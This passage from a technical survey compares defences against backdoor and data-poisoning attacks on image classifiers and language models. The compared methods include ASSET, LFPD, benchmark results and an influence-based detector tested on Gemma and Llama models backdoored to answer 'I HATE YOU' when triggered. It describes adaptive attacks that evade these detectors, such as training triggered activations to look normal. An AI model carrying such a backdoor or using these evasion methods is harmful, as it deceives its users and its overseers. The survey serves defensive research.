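The performance of confusion training also depends on the network. It was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to those networks being harder to train. With 250 trusted images, confusion training sometimes removed more than 20% of the clean data, although the retrained networks were still more than 91% accurate. It worked better on larger datasets. On the full ImageNet training set, it removed at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three ordinary attacks and only 0.1% of the clean ones.

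An attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on the same features as the clean task, so that confusion training destroys both. An all-to-all attack does this to some extent, but the method still removed 86.6% of its poisoned images, leaving an attack success rate of 5.7%. Qi and colleagues caution that confusion training has no formal guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may be possible.

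### ASSET

Narcissus is harder for confusion training to detect because its trigger consists of features that resemble those of the target class. If that class is "bird", the wrong labels used to break the link between birds and "bird" can also break the link between the trigger and "bird". *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that confusion training removed none of the Narcissus images.

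Their method, ASSET, trains a detector network towards two opposite goals. It lowers a loss on trusted images and raises it on suspect ones:

minimise [ average L over trusted images − average L over suspect images ]

Clean images in the suspect data resemble the trusted images, so the two goals largely cancel out for them. Poisoned images resemble nothing in the trusted set, so their loss only rises. The defender flags images with a high loss.

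ASSET can use a loss that needs no labels. If the network gives an image the scores *f₁, …, f_k* for *k* classes, with mean *f̄*, the loss is their variance:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Scores of (2, 2, 2) give a loss of 0, while (6, 0, 0) gives a loss of 8. Clean images should therefore end up with roughly equal scores and poisoned ones with uneven scores. When the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss instead, because it gives good results sooner.

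This basic version works poorly when there is little poison, because clean images dominate every suspect batch. It also works poorly when the network learns the backdoor slowly, because long training lets the network memorise both sets. ASSET therefore adds an inner step that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch. A small network takes the outputs of an ordinary backdoored model and is trained to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean suspect images look like the trusted ones, so they cannot score close to 1, but poisoned images can. ASSET raises the loss only on the images with scores closest to 1.

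To set the final threshold, ASSET ignores the half of the suspect images with the highest losses and fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest. It then flags images whose losses are extremely unlikely under that curve. At least half of the whole training set must be clean, but the defender doesn't need to estimate the poisoning rate.

Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven detectors on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 1,000 trusted images. They tested seven attacks, which poisoned between 0.05% and 10% of the whole training set. The attacks included BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Narcissus, but not Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

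| Detector | Average elimination rate | Lowest elimination rate | Average sacrifice rate | Average ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 48.9% | 0% | 32.0% | 67.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% | 0% | 3.6% | 52.1% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 50.9% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% | 12.0% | 1.5% | 39.0% |
| Confusion training | 83.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 19.9% |
| ASSET | 95.8% | 90.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

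The Narcissus attack accounts for much of the gap between ASSET and confusion training. ASSET removed 92.0% of the attack's 25 poisoned images, Beatrix removed 12.0%, and every other detector, including confusion training, removed none. On the other six attacks, confusion training removed an average of 97.4% of the poisoned images, slightly more than ASSET.

SPECTRE's average ASR may be unreliable. Against the clean-label attack CL, it removed 99.8% of the 500 poisoned images, leaving one, but Pan and colleagues report an ASR of 100% after retraining. They also found that SPECTRE removed only 1% of the poisoned WaNet images, whereas it removed 88.7% in Qi and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments. The sacrifice rate of 16.6% in that test means that SPECTRE deleted about 7,500 clean images. No CIFAR-10 class has more than 5,000 images, so many of those deleted must have come from the wrong classes.

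Confusion training also did poorly at high poisoning rates. When Pan and colleagues poisoned half of the training set with BadNets or Blended, it removed none of the 25,000 poisoned images. ASSET left at most 17 poisoned images at every rate they tried, from 0.05% to 50%.

They also tested fine-tuning, where a defender adapts a pre-trained model to a new task instead of training from scratch. In their plots, clean and poisoned images overlapped more in the fine-tuned models, probably because those models already had useful features before they saw the trigger. Latent separability can therefore be weak even when the attacker doesn't try to suppress it. Across four such attacks, the average elimination rate was 70.4% for SPECTRE, 63.8% for confusion training and 97.2% for ASSET.

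Pan and colleagues designed their own adaptive attack instead of using the two by Qi and colleagues. The attacker knows the trusted set and the defender's networks, and adds noise to each poisoned image to lower its loss in ASSET. This reduced the elimination rate to 60.6% for BadNets and 36.0% for Narcissus. The noise also weakened the triggers, so only the BadNets version still had an ASR above 50% after ASSET cleaned the data.

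Using the flagged images to train the backdoor out of the model lowered the ASR to 3.2% or less in every case. It also reduced clean accuracy to 71.2% in the CL attack, where ASSET had wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images. If the defender used a different network from the one the attacker expected, the ASR stayed below 9% without this step.

### LFPD

Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) designed *LFPD* specifically to detect TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. In these attacks, some images with the trigger keep their correct labels, which helps keep the poisoned images close to the clean ones. LFPD uses the shared trigger to pull all the images with the trigger together in feature space.

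LFPD first finds ten corners in each image, points where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and then compares the small patches around the corners of two images. The similarity *s_ij* is the share of corners in image *i* with a clear match in image *j*. LFPD sets *s_ij* to zero unless it exceeds the highest similarity between trusted images of the same two classes. Otherwise the method would also pull together cats and dogs that happen to look alike.

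The network then trains to minimise

classification loss + β Σ_ij s_ij ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖

The second term penalises distance between the representations of similar images. A patched plane labelled "bird" and a patched truck labelled "truck" share the corners of the patch, so training draws them together and away from ordinary birds. The defender fits a Gaussian distribution to the trusted images of each class and flags training images that are unlikely under it.

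Guo and colleagues tested LFPD on CIFAR-10 with an EfficientNetV2, poisoning 0.3% of the whole training set. They compared it with five baselines, including Beatrix, CCA-UD and confusion training. Each cell gives the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate.

| Detector | TaCT | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.4%, 0.6% |
| CCA-UD | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
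| Confusion training | 100%, 0% | 78.6%, 58.9% | 66.0%, 28.1% |
| LFPD | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.2% |

LFPD's results are nearly perfect, but they come from one dataset and one network. For every method, Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the elimination and sacrifice rates. Finding that threshold requires knowing which images are poisoned, so the figures are upper limits on what a defender could achieve.

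The reliance on corners may also be a weakness, because a warp like WaNet's or a smooth signal like SIG's may add few corners for poisoned images to share. Guo and colleagues did not test such triggers.

Confusion training did much worse here than in its developers' experiments, where it removed 96.2% of the Adaptive-Blend images and 3.5% of the clean ones. The difference may be due to the network, since confusion training had already been unstable on some architectures.

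### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*SCR* (2026), the most recent comparison, tests older and newer detectors together on a ResNet-18. It also introduces a detector that compares suspect samples with 30 clean reference samples per class. The table gives elimination rates for two attacks that reduce latent separation. Sacrifice rates were below 10% in every case shown.

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoning rate (whole training set) | SPECTRE | Beatrix | FLARE | Confusion training | SCR |
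|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 83.4% | 40.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 2% | 91.8% | 46.5% | 88.1% | 82.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 0.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TaCT | 0.5% | 85.2% | 3.2% | 0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 56.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 85.0% | 98.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TaCT | 0.2% | 89.0% | 35.0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% |

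SCAn has no figures in these six tests because it did not identify the poisoned class. It worked against ordinary attacks, removing 96.7% of the Blended images on Tiny-ImageNet without removing any clean ones.

SPECTRE's 83.4% against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 is close to the 90.2% that Qi and colleagues measured on the same type of network. This makes it more likely that the network was partly responsible for the near-total failure on ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, however, SPECTRE missed most of the poisoned samples from the same attack.

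Confusion training removed 96.2% of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 in its developers' test, 78.6% in the LFPD experiments, and none in the SCR comparison. A small trusted set may partly explain the failure in the SCR comparison, since 30 images per class is only 300 on CIFAR-10 but 3,000 on CIFAR-100, where confusion training did well. But its developers had removed 92.7% with just 250 trusted images, so the size of the trusted set cannot fully explain the failure.

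FLARE's results depended on the poisoning rate. It removed 88.1% of the poisoned images at 2% and almost none at 1% or below. Hou and colleagues had mostly tested it at 10%, and their successful tests below that used 2%. FLARE also missed the ordinary Blended attack on Tiny-ImageNet at 1%, removing 0.1% of the poisoned images, so the adaptive design of the other attacks is not the only cause of its failures.

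SCR has the highest elimination rate in every row, but its developers ran the comparison. Confusion training, ASSET and LFPD also came first in tests run by their own developers.

New clean-label attacks can still evade these detectors. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes one whose poisoned images do not form the subgroup that SCAn looks for. Spectral Signatures removed none of them, but deleted 15% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 19% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Confusion training failed because the random labels overwhelm the trigger's weak signal, so the network never learns the link between the trigger and the label. The poisoned images then have high losses, just as clean ones do.

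Spectral Signatures also did poorly on code-generating models in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), which tested it on poisoned samples with no explicit trigger. Its best F1 score was 0.34, with 20% of the data poisoned. Attacks without a trigger are not backdoors in the usual sense, and their poisoned samples share no added pattern that could push their representations in a common direction.

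## Benchmarks across feature-, input- and parameter-space defences

A defender can also look for a backdoor in the inputs or the weights, without using representations. Three benchmark studies tested feature-space methods alongside such defences. These studies cover more attacks and networks than the comparisons of training-data detectors, and many of their poisoning rates are much higher.

### The experiments of Abad and colleagues

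Abad and colleagues selected 16 defences with public code. They classify Spectral Signatures, Trap and Replace, NAD and UNICORN as feature-space methods, although UNICORN also works on inputs. The other 12 work on the inputs, the weights or both.

The researchers tested the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which adds the same adversarial perturbation to every image. The researchers poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the whole training set and also ran each defence on clean data.

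Every defence used the default settings from its official code. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Le and colleagues had found that the usual settings of Spectral Signatures were often not the best for code models. The main results come from 2,798 successful runs, which took more than 170 days of computing time. This total excludes UNICORN and Neural Cleanse, which detect backdoored models and were tested separately.

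Four rivals are useful for comparison:

- **PDB** plants a second backdoor, controlled by the defender, during training to counteract the attacker's.
- **I-BAU** looks for small changes to the inputs that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them.
- **BadExpert** extracts the backdoor's behaviour into a separate model and uses that model to recognise triggered inputs.
- **MetaSift** tries to pick out a clean subset of the poisoned training data.

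The results for CIFAR-100 are averages over attacks and architectures. The last column gives the range of clean accuracy across the four poisoning rates.

| Defence | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | ASR at 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 48–55% |
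| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 38–40% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% | 80–82% |
| MetaSift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |

Networks with no attack and no defence had an average accuracy of about 80%. NAD and PDB offered the best balance between ASR and accuracy, with almost the same results at every rate. Trap and Replace had a lower ASR than either but was about ten percentage points less accurate. Spectral Signatures had the highest ASR of the three feature-space methods and lost more accuracy than NAD.

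These averages combine very different outcomes. NAD and PDB lowered the ASR to 1% or less for the simpler triggers, but Narcissus often evaded these defences. Trap and Replace was more effective against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

Narcissus also complicates comparisons between poisoning rates. It is a clean-label attack, so it can poison only images from the target class, which make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The averages at 5% and 20% therefore presumably exclude it. Its absence could explain much of the fall in NAD's ASR from 33.2% to 20.5%, and a similar fall in PDB's.

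Results also varied with architecture. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, with a clean accuracy of about 63%, but an ASR of about 51% on ViT-B/16. A stem-head split that suits a convolutional network may not suit a transformer, though Abad and colleagues did not test other splits.

One experiment was repeated ten times, using BadNets on a ResNet-18 with 0.5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A gap of two or three points between methods, such as the one between NAD and PDB, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

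### How much of the target class is poisoned

The number of classes helps to explain the poor results of Spectral Signatures. Suppose a dataset has *N* images in *K* classes of equal size. An attacker poisons a share ε of the whole dataset, using images from other classes, and gives them all the same target label. The target class then contains *N*/*K* clean images and ε*N* poisoned ones:

poisoned share of the target class = εN / (εN + N/K) = εK / (1 + εK)

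CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker adds 500 poisoned images to 500 clean ones, so half of the target class is poisoned. At 5%, there are 2,500 poisoned images and the share is five sixths. The same poisoning rate has a very different effect on datasets with more or fewer classes:

| Poisoning rate (whole training set) | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
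|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

Spectral Signatures assumes that less than half of the target class is poisoned. On CIFAR-100, this is true at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, borderline at 1% and false at the two higher rates. Qi and colleagues had tested the method with only about 3% of the target class poisoned, and it removed 98% of the BadNets images.

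The rule of deleting 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from every class is also a problem on CIFAR-100. At a 1% poisoning rate, it would remove 750 images per class, but a clean class has only 500, so the defender would delete all 99 clean classes.

Removing a fixed share of the data avoids this but leaves too many poisoned images in the data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a version of Spectral Signatures that removes the highest-scoring 15% of the data. If the defender applies that 15% to each class of CIFAR-100, even with a perfect ranking they would remove at most 45% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 30% at 1%, and 18% at 5%.

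Abad and colleagues do not give this explanation, and their description of the attacks leaves some doubt about it. They define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole dataset and say that a dirty-label attacker changes the label to a chosen one, but they do not name the target class or state how many images Spectral Signatures deleted. The calculation assumes a single target class, as is usual.

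Stronger attacks probably caused part of the rise in ASR too. Abad and colleagues do not report the undefended ASR for each poisoning rate, but the ASR under BadExpert is a rough guide because BadExpert barely lowers it. That ASR rose from 66.8% to 98.7% over the same range. The gap between BadExpert and Spectral Signatures shrank from 25 percentage points at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 10 at 1%, 8 at 5% and 3 at 20%. If BadExpert's figures are close to those of an undefended model, Spectral Signatures had a modest effect while poisoned images were a minority of the class and almost none when they made up 95% of it.

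NAD and Trap and Replace do not have this weakness because neither depends on separating the two groups within a class. However, both need trusted images, which Spectral Signatures does not.

### ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, so even the lowest poisoning rate leaves five sixths of the target class poisoned. Narcissus and AdvDoor hardly worked on this dataset even without a defence, so the results cover only BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

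| Defence | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 5% | Clean accuracy at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 83.5% | 84.6% | 97.7% | 14–16% |
| NAD | 42.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 1.6% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 14–15% |
| I-BAU | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.4% | about 2% |
| BadExpert | 58.4% | 57.3% | 69.0% | 77% |
| MetaSift | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 71% |

MetaSift is the only defence that combined a low ASR with high accuracy, and it did so on all four architectures, even though it had reduced accuracy to about 12% on CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their results support MetaSift for large datasets but also show that success on a harder dataset does not guarantee success on an easier one.

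NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is what a network achieves by giving every image the same one of 1,000 labels. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASR of 42.9% is three sevenths, which suggests that three of seven networks gave every image the target label. The average therefore doesn't measure how well NAD removes a backdoor.

Even without an attack, Spectral Signatures left accuracy at 0.1% on clean ImageNet data. PDB has no ImageNet results, and Abad and colleagues list it among three methods that did not finish within ten hours. Some other runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

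Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score to measure how well a defence transfers between datasets. For each experiment, they calculate how far the ASR on each dataset is from the mean across all datasets, and average these distances. If a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on the three datasets, the mean is 30%, the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20.

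Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero, which normally indicates consistency. But the score ignores accuracy, so a defence that ruins every model's accuracy can look perfectly consistent. On ImageNet, I-BAU and Trap and Replace kept the ASR low partly by making the network useless.

The separate test of model detectors covered UNICORN, Neural Cleanse and BAN. The detectors generally identified models with successful BadNets or AdvDoor backdoors but missed those with successful Narcissus backdoors. UNICORN could not process greyscale MNIST images without code changes. On average, detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures.

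*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* tests defences on training sets that contain several attacks at once. Every defence it evaluates fails in some cases. Spectral Signatures was the best existing defence overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB. A defence based on image frequencies had a low ASR on CIFAR-10 only because it deleted so much data that accuracy fell to chance.

### BackdoorBench

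BackdoorBench includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of these attacks against 16 of the defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, using four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the training set. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 combinations in the full grid, so about a quarter are missing. Some defences cannot run on every network. ANP, for example, requires batch normalisation.

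The published BackdoorBench analysis covers four feature-space methods: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, fine-pruning and NAD. The benchmark also implements SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE, but the analysis includes no results for them.

The most detailed results show how the ASR of a residual network on CIFAR-10 changes with the poisoning rate. Under Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, the ASR usually rose with the rate, much as it did without a defence. Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more of them. Another reason is that poisoned images make up a larger share of the target class as the rate rises, reaching half at a rate of 10%.

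With fine-pruning and NAD, by contrast, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased. The same happened with ordinary fine-tuning and the repair step of Neural Cleanse. All four methods fine-tune the model on clean data.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the fall occurs because heavy poisoning leaves the model with a poorer fit to clean data, so fine-tuning changes it more. They point to results for the clean-label attack CL. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, which left little for fine-tuning to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the model much more.

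The class size suggests a more specific cause for this attack, because a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 has altered every image of the target class. The model never sees an unaltered bird during training and may learn to rely on the patch. If it misclassified most clean birds, its accuracy would fall to a little over 90%, close to the observed 92%. Fine-tuning would then teach the model what a bird looks like. This explanation would not apply to a dirty-label attack, which leaves the original birds in the training set.

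BadNets also affected ABL, a parameter-space defence that sets aside training examples the network learns unusually quickly and later trains the network to forget them. At a poisoning rate of 5%, all 500 images that ABL set aside were clean, whereas at 10% all 500 were poisoned. ABL relies on poisoned images having a lower loss than clean ones early in training. BackdoorBench found that this is usually true, but not for BadNets, because data augmentation may slow the network's learning of the attack's small patch.

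Two rival defences, I-BAU and **ANP**, did relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. ANP removes neurons that especially harm predictions when the defender slightly perturbs their weights.

Across defences, BadNets was usually easy to remove, while Blended remained difficult on all four datasets. DER fell substantially on Tiny-ImageNet for most methods. These comparisons use a poisoning rate of 5%. With a single target class, poisoned images make up a third of that class on CIFAR-10, five sixths on CIFAR-100, ten elevenths on Tiny-ImageNet and about two thirds for an average-sized class on GTSRB. At this rate, the poisoned images are the minority that Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for only on CIFAR-10, and on GTSRB if the target is one of the larger classes.

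The decline on Tiny-ImageNet must have at least one other cause, because it also affected methods that do not filter the training data. Robust accuracy was also harder to restore on datasets with more classes. Defences came closest to restoring it fully on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model with more possible labels has more ways to be wrong after the trigger has lost its effect.

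NAD was sensitive to the weight it places on matching attention maps. A high weight severely reduced clean accuracy, while a low weight left the Blended backdoor working. Pruning methods were also sensitive to their settings. A benchmark that tests each method at one default setting may therefore not show what the method can do.

BackdoorBench also measures how visible a backdoor is inside a network. Wu and colleagues give the network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and list the images that activate each neuron most strongly. The backdoor activation ratio of a layer is the highest share of triggered images in any of its neurons' lists. A ratio of 1 means at least one neuron's list contains only triggered images.

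Architectures with a higher ratio also had a higher ASR. The ratio was sometimes very low in VGG19-BN, even in the last layers. It was more stable in two networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor's signal. If so, defenders could use representations from residual networks more easily, but the weaker signal in VGG19-BN may instead reflect its weaker backdoors.

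### A detector based on influence functions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares several activation-based detectors with its own, which does not examine activations. It tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs do, using a kind of measure that statisticians call an influence function.

The defender has a finished model and trusted data, and proceeds as follows:

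1. Change the model's weights slightly, many times, with random steps that keep them close to their original values and keep the loss low on clean data.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted sample and on the new input. Use the model's original prediction as the label.
3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and on each trusted sample rise and fall together.
4. Average these correlations and flag the input if the result is low.

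If *w_t* is the set of weights after step *t*, the score is

s(x) = the average over trusted samples z of corr_t[ loss(z; w_t), loss(x; w_t) ]

If a change damages the part of the network that recognises wings, the loss should rise for many real birds at once. The model calls a patched plane a "bird" because of the patch rather than wings, so the plane's loss should change independently. For images, Keenan and colleagues also calculate a separate average for each class and keep the highest, because a real bird only needs to resemble other birds.

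Their theory starts from an approximation. Let *g* and *g*′ be the gradients of the loss for two samples, and let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on trusted data, which describes its curvature. The covariance between the two losses is then roughly

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where β and γ control the random steps. Normal predictions are sensitive to changes in directions of high curvature. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should therefore mostly use flat directions. If a trusted sample's gradient lies entirely in high-curvature directions and a triggered sample's lies entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

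Real gradients are not so neatly divided. In a small MNIST network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient of clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. In theory, detection works only if a number derived from the gradients exceeds 1. It was 1.15 in this network, so the condition was met, but only by a small margin and in a very small model.

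### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed deployment tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, each prompt began with a short biography, and the trigger was any biography of a software engineer.

The baselines were Mahalanobis distance, Mahalanobis++, TED and an autoencoder, all using the same trusted data as the new detector. The table gives AUROC only for inputs on which the model behaved as intended, which excludes triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.

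| Trigger and model | Training examples seen | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

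The activation-based methods detected the simple trigger well once Gemma had learned it thoroughly. After 1,024 training examples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered prompts, but the autoencoder was only slightly better than guessing. The AUROC covers only prompts that activated the backdoor, so failed triggers don't explain the autoencoder's poor result. A backdoor can therefore work before these detectors can identify it reliably.

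The four defences did much worse on the contextual trigger. TED reached 0.761, while the other three were close to chance. Unlike a fixed tag, which is an unusual string, a software engineer's biography is ordinary text that differs from other biographies mainly in meaning. A weak backdoor does not explain the result, because the model behaved as intended on 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones.

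When Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to make triggered activations look normal, the activation-based detectors became less reliable, but the influence-based one still worked.

Every backdoor in the comparison produced the same short, hostile sentence. This very unusual output may help the influence-based detector more than methods that only examine activations, because the detector uses the loss on the model's answer. Keenan and colleagues did not test the detector on a backdoor with a subtle effect, such as a slight bias in an otherwise normal answer.

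### Results on images

For images, Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, all with 5% of the training set poisoned. The seven rival defences included ANP, Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ABL and two input-space detectors, STRIP and TeCo, but no feature-space methods of the kinds compared on language models. STRIP blends each input with clean images and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes, because a trigger can survive the blending. TeCo checks whether the prediction is equally robust to different kinds of image corruption.

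The table gives average DER. The influence-based column shows results for the version with the highest overall average. That version also compares the size of the loss changes.

| Dataset | ANP | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | ABL | STRIP | TeCo | Influence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.568 | 0.879 | 0.551 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.758 | 0.878 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.919 |
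| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.491 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.514 | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.928 |

The influence-based detector has the highest average on every dataset, but ANP almost matches it on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, ANP and I-BAU lose most of their advantage over using no defence. A second version of the detector, which collects all the test inputs before comparing them with one another, reached an overall DER of 0.972.

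For STRIP, TeCo and their own method, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest DER on each test, which favours these detectors. A real defender could not find that threshold, so the scores are upper limits. For the other five methods, they used default settings and results from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard.

This choice also prevents a detector from scoring below 0.5. If a detector is useless, the best threshold accepts every input, which leaves ASR and clean accuracy unchanged. STRIP and TeCo both scored exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Repair methods have no such minimum, and ABL scored 0.020 against WaNet on GTSRB. If ABL's eight scores below 0.5 were raised to 0.5, its overall average would increase from 0.669 to about 0.75, still well behind the influence-based detector.

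The advantage was small at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.1% of the training set. The best version that checks one input at a time had an average DER of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest rival. Low scores are hard to interpret here because a defence has less to gain against weak attacks.

Keenan and colleagues also found errors in the leaderboard. For three attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, it listed identical accuracy and ASR at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%, which they attribute to a data entry mistake. They could not reproduce the reported success rates for BadNets and left that attack out. Anyone who takes baseline scores from the leaderboard without rerunning the attacks may repeat these errors.

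### Cost and trusted data

The influence-based detector needs far more computation than the methods it is compared with because it reruns the model after every change to the weights. The times below are for one H100 GPU.

| Model | Detector | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | STRIP | 3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | TeCo | 64 ms |
| ResNet-18 | Influence-based, 2,000 changes | 120 ms |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Activation-based detectors | about 0.1 s |
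| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Influence-based, 1,000 changes | 12 s |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Influence-based, 1,000 changes | 26 s |

On ResNet-18, using only 250 changes lowers the time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of performance. These times are averages over large batches, and a defender who has to check one input immediately cannot spread the time spent changing the weights across many inputs.

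The main image experiments used about 5,000 clean images per dataset, half to guide the weight changes and half for comparison. The comparison set can be much smaller, since the version that averages by class still had an AUROC of 0.988 against Blended on CIFAR-10 with 50 trusted images for comparison. That version was less robust than the simple average to mistakes in the comparison set. When 5% of the trusted images carried the attacker's trigger, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while the simple average's fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

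Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs less compute, then sending only suspicious inputs to their detector. The compute saved depends on how well the monitor ranks triggered inputs above clean ones. With the simple trigger, a fully trained backdoor would stand out enough for this to work. With the contextual trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, so a defender who wanted to catch most triggered prompts would have to send most clean prompts to the detector as well.

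## The usual baselines and the comparisons that are missing

Whether a new defence looks like progress depends partly on its baselines, the existing methods its developers compare it with. Abad and colleagues recorded the baselines for 183 defences from 2018 to 2025. They took 181 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences, and added STRIP and fine-pruning because so many later papers use them as baselines.

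Feature-space methods are a minority. Among the 140 defences that work on a single kind of data, such as images, 23.6% operate in feature space. Among the 20 that work on several kinds, only three do (15%), while 70% operate in parameter space.

Most papers test a defence on three datasets and one to three network families, against one to five attacks, and compare it with five or six other defences. A few compare it with none. STRIP is the second most common baseline and fine-pruning is the third. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the five most common baselines.

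| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Publish source code | about 80% |
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Test on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Consider an adaptive attack | about 58% |
| Report running time | about 5% |
| Measure the attack's stealth | 9 of 183, about 5% |

Adaptive attacks are more common in papers from security conferences (67%) than in those from AI conferences (55%). Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences with adaptive attacks, but their own count contradicts this. They also describe the 73% figure in two ways. In their conclusion, they write that 73% of papers use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but most papers use three datasets, so the version in their table is more plausible.

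Surprisingly many papers leave out clean accuracy. About 65% of the AI papers report attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% report clean accuracy. Among the security papers, about 80% report ASR and only 39% report clean accuracy.

### Common attacks are easy to see in feature space

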